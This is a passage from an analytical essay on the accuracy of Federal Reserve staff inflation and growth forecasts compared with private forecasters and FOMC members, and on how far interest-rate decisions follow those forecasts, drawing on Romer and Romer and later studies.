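The difference in period seems to matter most. The Romers studied years when inflation rose above 10 percent and fell back again, while in most of the Dallas years it stayed between 1 and 4 percent. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because the Romers also tested the CPI for the 1980s and early 1990s, and β was still greater than 1 against every private forecaster four or more quarters ahead. The difference between the two tests can't explain much, since the Dallas figures imply a β of only about 0.4.

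### Early data, money and judgment

The Romers reject the simplest explanation for the staff's lead, early access to official statistics. The staff received figures on inflation and unemployment at most a few days before the public did, and they usually finished their forecast well before two of the three private sources did. Early data should also help most with forecasts for the current quarter, where the staff's advantage on inflation was smallest.

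Because it supervises banks, the Federal Reserve also has some data that private firms never see. Studies by Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, which Hubert describes, found that its confidential ratings of banks' health would have improved private forecasts of inflation and unemployment, even those made a year after supervisors collected the information. The studies do not show how much of the staff's lead came from these ratings.

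The Romers' explanation was that the staff were better at interpreting information everyone had, because the Federal Reserve spent far more on forecasting than even the largest private firm. Work by Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright, which Hubert and the Dallas study both cite, supports this. They applied statistical methods to a large set of data that was available when the staff made each forecast, but the resulting inflation forecasts were still less accurate than the staff's. The staff must have been adding judgment or knowledge from elsewhere.

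D'Agostino and Whelan doubt that the size of the Board's staff explains its whole lead over outside forecasters. The Board still had a large staff after 1991, but its advantage in forecasting a year ahead faded while its advantage for the current quarter survived. Extra people help most with short-term forecasts. One economist can follow changes in state sales taxes while another tracks discounts on new cars, and together they can work out the next inflation figure. Whelan had been on the Board team that did this work. He and D'Agostino add that the short-term advantage probably doesn't matter much for policy, because interest rates cannot affect inflation that soon.

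Their argument assumes that private forecasters did not improve. El-Shagi, Giesen and Jung (2012), in *Does Central Bank Staff Beat Private Forecasters?*, point out that private firms kept improving their methods from the mid-1980s and that many adopted state-of-the-art models. The staff's resources could have given them a lead that they later lost as private forecasters caught up.

### Knowing what the committee would do

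Because the staff work for the people who set interest rates, they may have had a better idea than outsiders of what those people would do. The Romers gave two reasons for doubting that this explained why the staff's inflation forecasts were more accurate. First, interest rates have little effect on inflation for at least three or four quarters, but the staff's forecasts were already more accurate at one or two. Second, if the staff had been relying on knowledge that the committee was about to raise rates, they would have forecast lower inflation than outsiders did. Instead, when the Federal Reserve raised its target rate by one percentage point, the staff's inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point higher than private forecasts. It seems that the staff foresaw higher inflation and the committee raised rates in response.

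This shows that the staff knew something besides the committee's plans, though knowing the plans may still have helped, particularly in forecasting a year or more ahead. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that insiders in the 1970s and 1980s had a better sense of how much inflation the committee would tolerate. In the early 1980s, for example, a forecaster who knew that Volcker meant to keep policy tight had good reason to expect inflation to fall.

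El-Shagi, Giesen and Jung (2016), in *Revisiting the relative forecast performances of Fed staff and private forecasters*, found that the staff forecast better partly because they knew more about future interest rates. Guisinger and colleagues tried to isolate this advantage. They used the prices of futures contracts, which are effectively bets on short-term interest rates, to identify when investors had correctly anticipated the path of rates, and used the path assumed in the Greenbook to do the same for the staff. Investors were almost never right when the staff were wrong, which suggests that the staff's assumption contained real information.

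When only the staff had the path right, their forecasts for two or more quarters ahead passed a test of whether a committee could ignore private forecasts. When both sides had it right or both had it wrong, the staff's forecasts failed. Guisinger and colleagues conclude that knowing the path was a main source of the staff's advantage. But the weights behind these results are nearly the same. Four quarters ahead, the staff forecasts had a weight of 0.54 when only the staff had the path right and 0.61 when neither side had an advantage, while the private forecasts had a weight of about 0.1 in both cases. The first group had 42 forecasts and the second had 160. Forecasts are much more likely to fail the test when there is four times as much data, so the results may differ more because of the size of the groups than because of what the staff knew.

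A separate, more helpful calculation in the same paper attributes 20 to 30 percent of the difference between the staff's and the private forecasters' mean squared errors to the private forecasters' errors in predicting interest rates. If that is about right, the staff's knowledge of the committee helped them, but most of their lead had other causes.

The part of the staff's lead over outside forecasters that comes from anticipating the committee's votes is less useful to the committee than the rest. Members already know their own plans, so they learn little new about the economy from it.

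### Calmer inflation and a more open central bank

Inflation became less persistent as well as lower. D'Agostino and Whelan calculate that before 1992, if inflation was one percentage point above its average in one quarter, it tended to be 0.84 points above it in the next, compared with only 0.32 points afterwards. A forecaster who spotted a rise early could therefore predict several quarters of high inflation before 1992, but after that most of the rise disappeared by the next quarter. The staff's and private forecasts together explained 65 percent of the variation in inflation a year ahead before 1992 and only 10 percent afterwards, so a better forecaster had few chances to outperform the others.

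Hubert objects that calm inflation affected everyone, so it shouldn't have hurt the staff in particular. That is true of the staff's proportional lead in accuracy, which survived the 1990s. Calm inflation can still explain why the absolute gap shrank and why regressions stopped detecting it, but not easily why Blue Chip forecasts became more accurate than the staff's after 2000.

If calm was the main cause, the staff's lead should return when the economy becomes turbulent, and some evidence suggests it does. El-Shagi and colleagues (2016) found that the staff outperformed private forecasters when uncertainty was high. Jung, El-Shagi and Giesen (2014), in *Does the federal reserve staff still beat private forecasters?*, reported the same result but found that the staff's relative performance was not robust to large shocks such as jumps in oil prices. Uncertainty usually rises in recessions,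 so the staff may be most useful then, but that is an inference.

The other popular explanation is that the Federal Reserve became more open. It began announcing its rate decisions in February 1994, issuing a statement after every meeting in 1999, and giving guidance about future rates in August 2003. Outsiders could then learn some of what the staff knew. Hoesch and colleagues found that the relationship between the staff's inflation forecasts, Blue Chip forecasts and actual inflation changed in the early 1990s, in about 2003 and in about 2008, and they link these shifts to changes in communication.

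The match in timing is fairly weak. For inflation two to four quarters ahead, the estimated date of the middle change is March 2003, but the margin of error runs from November 1995 to August 2008. Communication changed so often over those years that almost any date would have been close to a change. The horizons don't fit very well either. Guidance about interest rates should mainly help people forecast inflation a year or more ahead, yet the staff's advantage in the early 2000s faded for the current quarter and the next.

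The European Central Bank offers a small outside check because it publishes its staff's projections soon after they are made. El-Shagi and colleagues (2012) found that the bank's staff had less of an advantage over private forecasters than the Board staff did. They also cite an earlier study by Hubert, in which the European staff forecast inflation better than private forecasters for the current year but not for the next. These findings are consistent with the idea that publishing projections lets outsiders catch up. But the European data began only in 2000 and included fewer than 40 observations, and the Board staff were also losing their lead by then.

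Knowledge of the committee's plans probably accounts for less than half of the staff's original lead over outsiders, and better analysis for much of the rest. Calmer inflation then made the lead smaller and harder to measure. Central bank openness and better private forecasting may both have helped outsiders catch up, but existing studies can't show how much each contributed.

### What would settle the matter

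The forecasts from 2021 and 2022 will be the first made when inflation was high and the central bank was fairly open. If the staff did much better than private forecasters in those years, that would support the idea that stable inflation had hidden their skill. If they did no better, openness or improved private forecasting would more likely explain why they lost their lead. Either result would be limited evidence, since it would come from a single episode with one set of causes.

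Studies differ in whether they use the GDP deflator or the CPI, which private forecasts they include and which years they cover, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement is real. Economists could learn more from existing data by changing one of these choices at a time. A useful comparison would run from 1968 to the latest public forecasts and use both measures of inflation, every private source and both kinds of test. The Federal Reserve could also publish the average size of the staff's recent errors, without the forecasts themselves, so that outsiders would not have to wait five years to judge their accuracy. The Bank of England already publishes evaluations of its forecasts.

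To separate the staff's skill from their inside knowledge, researchers need forecasts that assume the same interest rates. The Board staff could prepare a second version of each forecast using the interest rates that investors expect. If that version still beat the private forecasts, knowledge of the committee's plans could not be the reason.

Kevin Warsh wants the Federal Reserve to say less about future interest rates, which would reverse part of the move towards openness that began in the 1990s. This may also incidentally test whether openness removed the staff's lead over outside forecasters. If it did, the lead should start to return, above all for inflation a year or more ahead. On the usual schedule, the staff's forecasts from 2027, the first full year of his chairmanship, will become public at the end of 2032.

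## Whether committee members improve on the staff's forecasts

Members of the FOMC have an advantage over private forecasters because they read the staff's forecast before they write their own, so a member with nothing to add can match the staff by copying it. Romer and Romer note that members could also revise their figures for about a week after the meeting, which gave them up to two weeks of newer data. Even so, the Romers found in 2008 that members had forecast inflation less accurately than the staff, and that anyone who had both forecasts should have ignored the members'.

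### What the Romers compared

From 1979 the committee sent Congress its forecasts of inflation, unemployment and economic growth every February and July. The February forecasts covered the current year, and the July ones covered the next year as well. The reports gave only the range of individual forecasts and, from 1983, a "central tendency", which usually left out the three highest and three lowest. Romer and Romer took the midpoint of the central tendency as the committee's forecast, or the midpoint of the range if the report gave no central tendency. They paired each one with the Greenbook forecast for the same meeting, which gave them 68 pairs for each variable through July 2001.

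They then ran the combination regression, with these results:

| Forecast of | Staff's weight | Members' weight | Staff's mean squared error | Members' mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 3 percent and the members forecast 3.5 percent. The best prediction from the regression, including its constant of −0.20, is then 2.75 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if the members had agreed with the staff. A higher forecast from the members was therefore, if anything, a reason to expect slightly lower inflation.

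The staff's weight would have been zero if members had made full use of the staff's forecast, but for inflation and unemployment it was close to 1 and statistically significant. The Romers conclude that members' efforts to improve on the staff's forecasts of those two variables were "counterproductive". For growth, neither weight was significant because the two forecasts were too similar for the regression to separate.

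Members' forecasts were modestly less accurate than the staff's. Members typically missed inflation by 0.94 points and the staff by 0.84. That difference was highly significant, while the differences for unemployment and growth were not. Almost half of the gap in mean squared error for inflation arose because members overpredicted it by more on average, by 0.38 points against the staff's 0.25. The squares of those averages are 0.14 and 0.06, and the difference between them accounts for 0.08 of the 0.18 gap.

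### Better forecasts of growth after 1991

The committee had become more expert over time, so the Romers also split their sample in half.

| Forecast of | Staff's weight, 1979–90 | Members' weight, 1979–90 | Staff's weight, 1991–2001 | Members' weight, 1991–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.54 | −0.54 | 0.84 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 1.59 | −0.66 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Growth | 0.86 | −0.03 | −0.81 | 1.74 |

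The weights on members' forecasts rose for all three variables, but only the weight for growth after 1991 was significantly above zero. In those years, for any given staff forecast, growth tended to be 1.74 points higher when the members' forecast was one point higher. Ignoring the members' growth forecasts would have meant losing useful information.

The exact weights are less reliable. The 1.74 has a margin of error running from about 0.3 to 3.1, and a negative weight on the staff's forecast makes little sense as a permanent rule. American growth was stronger than expected for several years in a row in the late 1990s. If members recognised this a little sooner than the staff, that one episode could have produced much of the result.

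### How much 68 forecasts can show

The committee forecast most years three times, once in July of the year before and twice in the year itself. The 68 forecasts therefore cover only 24 years, and the second half of the sample covers 12. Romer and Romer allowed for this overlap in a second set of estimates. For inflation, the members' weight was −0.38, with a margin of error from about −0.9 to 0.1, so members had little or nothing to add. For unemployment, the weight was 0.17, with a margin from about −0.5 to 0.8. The Romers describe the members' contribution as "essentially zero", but the unemployment data are also consistent with giving members half the weight.

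The sample is so small that a single meeting can affect the results. In July 1981 the members' forecasts for the following year were poor for all three variables. When the Romers left that observation out, the result for inflation hardly changed, but the result for growth became much more favourable to the members.

The midpoint is also a crude summary of what members thought. The midpoint of a central tendency depends on only two forecasts, the fourth lowest and the fourth highest, and the midpoint of a full range depends on only the lowest and the highest. The Romers had only ranges for the first seven reports, from 1979 to 1982, when inflation moved most. The midpoint can also differ from the median. In the individual forecasts for January 2010 in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2010), the median forecast for inflation that year was 1.4 percent, while the midpoint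 of the central tendency was 1.55 percent. The staff forecast 1.3 to 1.4 percent. Inflation was 1.2 percent, according to the first estimate in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2011), so the median was about as accurate as the staff's forecast and the midpoint was clearly less accurate.

Fifteen of the 17 participants forecast growth more accurately than the staff, who had predicted at least 3.6 percent in a year when the economy grew by 2.8 percent. One year is weak evidence, but the result fits the Romers' finding that members improved on the staff's growth forecasts after 1991.

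Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, reanalysed the same 68 observations and called the result a tie. The correlation between the staff's and members' forecasts was 0.99 for inflation and unemployment and 0.97 for growth. On median squared error, which a few large misses cannot dominate, the staff still did better on inflation (0.19 against 0.28), while members were slightly ahead on unemployment and growth. A tie is a fair summary of the three variables together, but it leaves out the staff's lead on inflation, which matters most for the committee's task.

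Franses and colleagues also argued that the Romers' regression was biased. They treated a member's forecast as expertise plus random error, and tried to remove the error with statistical methods that relied on past data. For inflation, one of these methods gave weights of 4.77 for the staff and −3.64 for the members, with margins of error of more than 4 points either way. These estimates are too imprecise to overturn the Romers' result. The objection is also irrelevant to a committee, which needs to know how much weight to give the forecasts that members actually submit, errors included. An ordinary regression estimates that weight.

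Their evidence for expertise has a similar weakness. They found that past forecasts and outcomes helped to explain the members' forecasts even after allowing for the staff's current forecast, and concluded that members had "significant expertise". The clearest influence was the members' own previous forecast. This shows that members did more than copy the staff, but the result would be the same if they were just slow to change their minds.

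### Whether members were reporting a worst case

Ellison and Sargent (2009), in *A defence of the FOMC*, accept the Romers' figures but reject the comparison between members' and staff forecasts. In their account, the staff report what they expect to happen, while members doubt the staff's model and report a worst case. Members then choose a policy that would still work tolerably well if the model were wrong. On this view, members' forecasts should not be judged by how often they come true.

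A one-line model shows the idea. Suppose the staff expect inflation to be m points above target, and the member considers that it might be w points further away. Large errors in the staff's model are less plausible than small ones, so the member picks the w that maximises:

(m + w)² − θw²

The first term is the damage from missing the target, and the second is a penalty for imagining something far-fetched. θ (theta) measures the member's trust in the staff's model. The maximum comes where m + w = θw, so:

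w = m / (θ − 1)

If m is 1 and θ is 5, w is 0.25 and the member reports inflation 1.25 points above target. With a target of 2 percent, the staff forecast 3 percent and the member 3.25 percent. A member who trusts the model less, with a θ of 2, would report 4 percent. If θ is 1 or less, there is no limit to how bad the worst case can get, which Ellison and Sargent call "neurotic breakdown".

A worst case like this adds no information to the staff's forecast, so it should get no weight in a regression. Ellison and Sargent confirmed this with a fuller model, in which policymakers also have to estimate the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain. They simulated 68 periods and ran the Romers' regression on the results. For inflation, the weights were 1.22 on the staff's forecast and −0.16 on the members', and for unemployment they were 1.02 and −0.15. Members' mean squared error for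 inflation was 27 percent higher than the staff's, compared with 25 percent in the real data. Members who understood the economy well could therefore have produced the Romers' results.

The simulation shows that this explanation is possible. A better test is whether members' forecasts were more pessimistic than the staff's. On average, members forecast inflation 0.13 points higher than the staff, which is consistent with this explanation. But they also forecast unemployment 0.06 points lower and growth 0.12 points higher, so they were more optimistic than the staff about both.

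Ellison and Sargent reply that a worst case can begin with low unemployment, because if unemployment falls too far and inflation rises, the committee may have to cause a slump later. Their full model has two versions of θ, one for trust in the staff's account of how the economy develops and one for trust in the staff's reading of the present. The model matches the average differences for inflation and unemployment with values of 76,383 and 238 respectively. They infer that members trusted the staff's account of how the economy works but worried about the reading of its current state.

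That reply is ingenious but not strong support. Ellison and Sargent chose two numbers to match two averages, but they had used a different value, 200, for both when reproducing the Romers' regressions. Their model also makes no separate prediction about growth.

On average, members forecast higher growth, lower unemployment and higher inflation than the staff. A simpler explanation is that they expected consumers and firms to spend more, which would produce all three differences. Reserve Bank presidents may have been responsible for much of the difference. *Do FOMC forecasts add value to staff forecasts?* (2013) found that presidents tended to forecast higher inflation, higher growth and lower unemployment than governors.

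The February 1991 meeting also fits this explanation better. Inflation had recently been around 6 percent, so a worst-case forecast would have been higher than the staff's. Members instead thought that the staff were too optimistic about growth and that inflation would be lower as a result. Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, was plainly describing what he expected when he told them that "the inflation forecast is too high" and cited what he was hearing from companies.

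### What members think they are forecasting

James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, thought neither side had quite understood what members did. He pointed out in *Discussion of Ellison and Sargent* (Bullard, 2009) that members base their forecasts on the policy they consider appropriate, while the Greenbook for many years assumed a constant or nearly constant interest rate. A member who thinks rates should rise ought to submit a different inflation forecast even if they agree with the staff about everything else. That forecast describes what the committee could achieve under the member's preferred policy, so the outcome may differ because the committee chooses another.

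This problem is serious for tests on recent forecasts but smaller for the Romers' test. *The Forecasts of Individual FOMC Members* (Marquez and Kalfa, 2021) reports that the committee formally adopted the instruction to assume appropriate policy only in 2007, six years after the Romers' sample ends. Earlier members may have made a similar assumption informally, but interest rates take a year or more to affect inflation, and most of the Romers' forecasts looked less than a year ahead.

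Bullard also noticed a puzzle in the Romers' suggestion that members sometimes act on their disagreements with the staff. If they do, the committee's decisions should surprise the staff and make the staff's forecasts less accurate, yet those forecasts were still more accurate than the members'. The same delay in the effects of policy probably explains this, since an unexpected interest rate decision would hardly affect inflation before the end of the forecast period.

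He found Ellison and Sargent's account more sensible than the Romers', but asked why members would do the worst-case analysis themselves when they could have the staff do it. He added that policymakers who kept forecasting the worst would eventually learn that pessimism didn't help. The committee also publishes its forecasts to tell the public what it expects, so publishing unlabelled worst cases would confuse people.

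Bullard thought that forecasts of either kind contain little information, because forecasters put most of their work into establishing the current state of the economy and then usually predict a slow return to normal. He cared more about what would happen if the committee did something it had never done before, which the models of the time could not reliably predict. The Romers' test doesn't measure members' judgment about that. Ellison and Sargent quote a related defence from Vincent Reinhart, a former director of the Board's monetary affairs division, who said that members "can be bad forecasters and good policymakers", provided that their different views of the outlook inform their choice of policy.

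### Later forecasts, and what members say

Members' forecasts seem to have improved after the Romers' sample ended. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers improved on the staff's forecasts in more recent years, and by more when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. This supports Donald Kohn's argument that members are most useful when the economy stops behaving as the models predict. Members' later deadline could also partly explain the finding, because an extra week of data helps more when conditions are changing fast.

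This is compatible with El-Shagi and colleagues' finding that the staff, too, outperform private forecasters when uncertainty is high, since forecasters have little chance to outperform one another in calm times.

Committee members' forecasts stay close to the staff's, which limits how much members could improve on them. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs the median FOMC forecast* compared the staff's forecasts with the committee's median through 2017, using 142 observations. For growth in the year after the meeting, the average gap was 0.21 percentage points. In the Romers' data, the staff typically missed growth by about 1.4 points. Even if members had moved 0.2 points in the right direction every time, they would have reduced that error only to about 1.2 points.

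Members also convey information in words. A member may submit the same growth forecast as the staff and then tell the meeting that employers in their region have stopped hiring. In *The FOMC versus the Staff: Do Policymakers Add Value in Their Tales?* (2023), Ilias Filippou, James Mitchell and My Nguyen of the Cleveland Reserve Bank examined whether such remarks improve forecasts. They ran language-processing software on almost forty years of FOMC transcripts and staff forecast documents to measure how much attention members and staff paid to different parts of the economy, and how positive or negative their language was. They then tested whether these measures helped to explain the range of outcomes for growth, unemployment and inflation. Members' remarks improved forecasts of all three, according to Central Banking's *FOMC members’ narratives add value to projections, finds paper*.

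This is a good reason not to judge members by their numerical forecasts alone. But turning speech into data involves many choices, and software that analyzes forty years of transcripts may find patterns that nobody at the meeting could have used. Members also speak about a week after the staff finish their forecast, so some of their information may be newer than the staff's.

Combining all members' forecasts into one figure may hide individuals who forecast well. Marquez and Kalfa examined members' forecasts of inflation and unemployment from 1992 to 2007, separately for the Board and each Reserve Bank. They tested whether outcomes matched the forecasts on average and moved one for one with them. The forecasts from Atlanta, Boston, Dallas, Kansas City and St. Louis failed, while those from the Board, Chicago and Cleveland passed. Passing means only that the test detected no systematic error,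 which is more likely in a small sample. Still, a committee could keep this kind of record for each member and compare it with the staff's to learn whose forecasts deserve weight.

Members' recent long-range inflation forecasts would be of little use for judging whether they understand inflation better than the staff. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, show that the median forecast for two or three years ahead is almost always very close to 2 percent, the committee's target. They read it as a statement of where policymakers want inflation to go. A member who expects policy to succeed would give the same number, however well they understand inflation. The closeness of these forecasts to 2 percent also counts against extending Ellison and Sargent's explanation to the present, since 2 percent is the committee's best case for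 inflation.

### Kevin Warsh's forecasts as a governor

Kevin Warsh's forecasts as a governor from 2006 to 2011, before he became chairman, show what can happen when a member rejects the reasoning behind the staff's forecasts. He tended to worry about inflation. InvestingLive's *Deep dive on Kevin Warsh* (2026) quotes transcripts from January 2007 in which he said he was "much more concerned about inflation prospects than about growth". A severe recession began that December.

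His main disagreement was over economic slack, meaning unused workers and equipment. With unemployment above 9 percent after the recession, most officials reasoned that workers could not demand large pay rises and firms could not easily raise prices, so inflation would stay low. Deep News' *Warsh's Decade-Old Projections Revealed*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says Warsh thought the crisis and government policy had raised unemployment permanently. Many of the unemployed would then not count as slack, and the economy would reach its limits sooner, so inflation could rise even while unemployment was high.

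By January 2011 he was one of four officials who expected inflation to reach 2 percent in 2013, and the only one of them who also expected a weak labour market. The Federal Reserve's list of that month's forecasts numbers the 18 participants instead of naming them, but only one set fits this description, so it is almost certainly his. The table compares that set with the staff's forecasts. Inflation and growth are measured over the year to the fourth quarter, and unemployment is the fourth-quarter average.

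| Forecast made in January 2011 | Warsh (probably) | Staff | Approximate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2011 | 1.7 | 1.3–1.4 | 2.5 |
| Inflation, 2012 | 1.9 | 0.9–1.0 | 1.7 |
| Inflation, 2013 | 2.0 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment, 2013 | 7.9 | 7.0–7.1 | 7.0 |
| Growth, 2013 | 3.1 | 4.6–4.7 | 2.7 |

Warsh predicted inflation more accurately than the staff for the first two years. Oil prices jumped soon after the meeting, which helps explain why inflation in 2011 was higher than either had forecast. But his argument implied that inflation would keep rising towards 2 percent while unemployment stayed high. By 2013 inflation had fallen to about 1 percent and unemployment to 7 percent, almost exactly as the staff had predicted.

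He was right that growth would disappoint. The staff's growth forecast for 2013 was nearly 2 points too high, while his was off by less than half a point. But he was wrong to infer higher inflation from weak growth. Unemployment kept falling after 2013, to 3.5 percent by 2020, and inflation stayed low, so most of the unemployment in 2011 cannot have been permanent.

Inflation surged in 2021, a decade after Warsh's warnings, following a pandemic and heavy government spending. Because it had different causes and came much later, it doesn't show that his warning about 2013 was right. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Warsh’s Old Forecasts Show How He Formed His Views on Inflation* notes that some people see his record as evidence of good instincts about inflation, which is too generous. If the committee had raised rates in 2011 to prevent the 2021 surge, it would have slowed an already weak recovery.

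The same member could therefore improve on the staff's growth forecast and mislead the committee about inflation. To use what Warsh knew, his colleagues would have had to separate his doubts about the recovery from his theory of prices before they knew how growth and inflation would turn out.

Warsh has said of the committee's projections that "these forecasts have been terrible," according to Deep News, and in June 2026 he declined to submit forecasts of either the economy or interest rates. Money and Banking's *Warsh's Communications Dilemma* (2026) cites news reports that he may scale back or scrap the published interest-rate projections. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thinks Warsh is probably right that the projections are more trouble than they are worth. But if members stopped submitting economic forecasts too, researchers could no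 longer test whether members improve on the staff's forecasts. The committee could avoid this by collecting members' forecasts privately and releasing them years later with the Tealbook.

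## How closely decisions follow the staff's forecast

A committee can ignore an accurate forecast or follow a poor one, so the staff's forecasting record does not show how much influence they have. Economists have mostly studied that influence by testing how well the staff's forecasts predict changes in interest rates. The forecasts predict these changes fairly well, but it is much harder to show that they caused the committee's decisions.

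### Predicting rate changes from the Greenbook

The standard method comes from a 2004 article by Romer and Romer, *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*. They wanted to measure how interest rates affect the economy, which is difficult because the FOMC tends to raise rates when it expects strong growth, so growth may stay strong after an increase even if the increase slowed it. The Romers therefore looked for rate changes that the economic outlook did not explain.

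They began by working out what the committee had meant to do at each meeting. For much of the period it announced no target for the federal funds rate, and the rate also moved for reasons the committee had not intended. The Romers read the records of each meeting to find the change that policymakers had in mind. They then estimated an equation of this kind:

intended change = constant + b × (existing rate) + c × (staff forecasts) + residual

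The equation included the staff's forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, along with the latest revisions to those forecasts. The rate change it predicts represents the committee's usual response to a Greenbook, and the residual is the monetary policy shock. If the committee would usually raise rates by 0.25 percentage points after a particular forecast but raises them by 0.5, the shock is +0.25.

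*Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC* (Croushore and van Norden, 2018) re-estimated the equation with data up to 2008. It explained between 23 and 31 percent of the variation in rate changes, depending on the years included. *Identifying Monetary Policy Shocks* (Aruoba and Drechsel, 2024) put the share at 50 percent for October 1982 to October 2008. That figure is probably higher because the sample leaves out the years just before, when the committee was trying to control bank reserves and let the funds rate swing widely.

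Even if the staff's numbers explain 50 percent of the variance in rate changes, the standard deviation of the shocks is still about 70 percent of the standard deviation of all rate changes. But a shock is only a departure from the committee's usual response to a few of the staff's numbers, and the staff give the committee much more than those.

### What the rest of the staff's documents add

Aruoba and Drechsel tested whether the text of the documents helped explain decisions. They identified 296 economic terms that the staff often used, such as "credit" and "output gap". For each mention of a term, a computer checked the ten words on either side, adding a point for each positive word and subtracting one for each negative word. This gave a score for every term at every meeting. They added the scores to the equation, along with many more of the staff's forecasts.

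| What the equation included | Variables | Variation in rate changes explained |
|---|---|---|
| The Romers' forecasts | 19 | 50% |
| A wider set of staff forecasts | 133 | 55% |
| Those forecasts and the text scores | 429 | 65% |
| The same, with squared terms | 858 | 75% |
| Forecasts, text scores and scores from four earlier meetings | 1,613 | 87% |
| All of these, with squared terms | 3,226 | 94% |

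The text of the staff's forecast contains information that the numbers leave out, so members who read only the numbers would miss part of the staff's advice. The numbers usually give the most likely outcome, and the text describes any risk that things will turn out differently. When the text was one standard deviation more positive than usual, unemployment a year later was almost half a percentage point lower than the staff had forecast. This is a problem for Svensson's division of labour, which relies on forecasts of the average outcome, not the most likely one.

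The 94 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the last equation has 3,226 variables and was estimated on only 210 meetings. Aruoba and Drechsel used ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small, and chose how small by testing predictions on meetings they had held back. That limits overfitting, but the 94 percent still measures how well the equation fits the meetings used to estimate it. The text they analyzed also included the Beige Book, so some of the fit comes from regional business reports and not from the Board staff's own judgment.

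An example from the paper shows why the figure should be read with caution. In November 1984 the committee cut rates by the equivalent of 0.75 percentage points. The staff had forecast that growth would rise from 2.75 percent to 3.5 percent, and one of the two policy options they presented was no change. Several members thought the forecast was too optimistic. Aruoba and Drechsel present this as members acting on a different view from the staff's, yet their equation predicts a cut of 0.53 points from the staff's documents. The text of those documents may have been more pessimistic than the headline forecast, but an equation this flexible could also match decisions that members reached for their own reasons.

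Croushore and van Norden added the staff's forecasts of the federal budget, a smaller change that is easier to interpret. They used the expected surplus or deficit, and an estimate of what it would be if unemployment stayed at a fixed level. The second measure separates changes in tax and spending policy from the effects of a boom or slump. Adding it increased the share explained from 29 to 36 percent, and adding both measures increased it to 39 percent. Some of what had looked like a departure from the staff's forecast was therefore a predictable response to the budget forecasts in the same document.

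Members can also learn about taxes and spending from the news, so this result does not prove that they relied on the staff. But the staff did offer more accurate forecasts of government revenue than the Congressional Budget Office, which has to assume that current law will not change.

### When members and staff forecast differently

A more direct test is to look at what the committee did when its members disagreed with the staff. Romer and Romer did this in 2008, using the members' forecasts from the twice-yearly reports to Congress. For each meeting, they subtracted the staff's forecast for the current year from the members' and tested whether the gap predicted the monetary policy shock. Their series of shocks ended in 1996, which left at most 35 meetings.

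The table shows how far rates departed from the usual response when members' forecasts were one percentage point higher than the staff's. The last column gives the approximate margin of error.

| Forecast of | Effect on the interest rate | Standard error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | +0.31 | 0.20 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| Unemployment | −0.50 | 0.25 | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| Growth | +0.31 | 0.16 | 0.0 to 0.6 |

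All three effects are in the direction expected if members acted on their own forecasts, but the ranges all include zero or come very close to it. When the Romers put the three gaps into one equation, each effect became smaller and none was statistically significant. Together the gaps explained 17 percent of the variation in the shocks.

Gaps as large as a full point were also rare. An inflation gap of one standard deviation, 0.28 points, implies a difference of only about 0.09 points in the interest rate. If members differed from the staff by one standard deviation on all three variables, and every difference favoured higher rates, the combined equation implies a rate about 0.2 points higher. That is close to the quarter-point by which the committee often changes rates.

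The Romers worried that members were acting on "information that is of little or negative value", since their forecasts of inflation and unemployment had added nothing to the staff's. But members' policy preferences may also have shaped their forecasts. Those who wanted higher rates had a reason to forecast higher inflation, and they could revise their forecasts after the vote. *Disagreement Between FOMC Members and the Fed's Staff* (Bennani, Kranz and Neuenkirch, 2017) cites a study by Tillmann which found that non-voting members tended to overpredict inflation when they favoured tighter policy.

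### Three meetings in the transcripts

To see whether members acted on these differences, the Romers read the transcripts of three meetings where members' inflation forecasts were far from the staff's. In July 1979 members expected clearly more inflation than the staff did. Henry Wallich, a governor, thought that "we may be underestimating inflation" and wanted room to raise rates if the dollar fell. Robert Mayo, president of the Chicago Reserve Bank, called the staff forecast reasonable but expected less growth and more inflation, and wanted to keep the funds rate at its relatively high level. The committee kept policy tight despite high unemployment and fear of a recession. The Romers concluded that members' higher inflation forecasts were one reason.

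In February 1982 members again forecast more inflation than the staff, and the committee again set a higher rate than usual. But the transcript contains little evidence that the forecasts were the reason. The money supply had grown enormously the month before, and members devoted much of the meeting to discussing how quickly people would spend the extra money. They seem to have raised rates to bring money growth back within its target range.

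Committee members overruled the staff most clearly in February 1991, when they thought the staff's forecasts of growth and inflation were too high. Alan Greenspan said the committee might have to cut rates further "as insurance". Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank, said he would "rather err on the side of too much stimulus". The committee set a lower rate than it usually would have, given the staff's forecast.

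Inflation turned out closer to the staff's forecast in 1979 and 1982, and closer to the members' in 1991. Only two of the three meetings support the idea that members acted on their own forecasts, and in one of those two the members forecast inflation better than the staff did. The three meetings also don't independently test the regression, because the Romers picked meetings that already fitted the pattern. A fairer test would include meetings where members disagreed strongly with the staff but did nothing unusual.

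Committee members who overestimated inflation in 1979 may still have chosen a better policy than an accurate forecast would have produced, if the committee's usual response to inflation was too weak. Inflation was very high that year, and the committee tightened policy much more sharply in October.

### Members' votes and a constructed staff recommendation

Bennani and colleagues compared individual votes between 1994 and 2011 with the interest rate the staff would have recommended. They had no record of such a recommendation, so they constructed one from the Greenbook forecasts using a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate according to inflation and either the output gap or unemployment. They estimated the weights in the formula from the committee's decisions, so their staff recommendation is the rate the committee would usually have chosen given the staff's forecast. A departure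 from it is much like the Romers' monetary policy shock.

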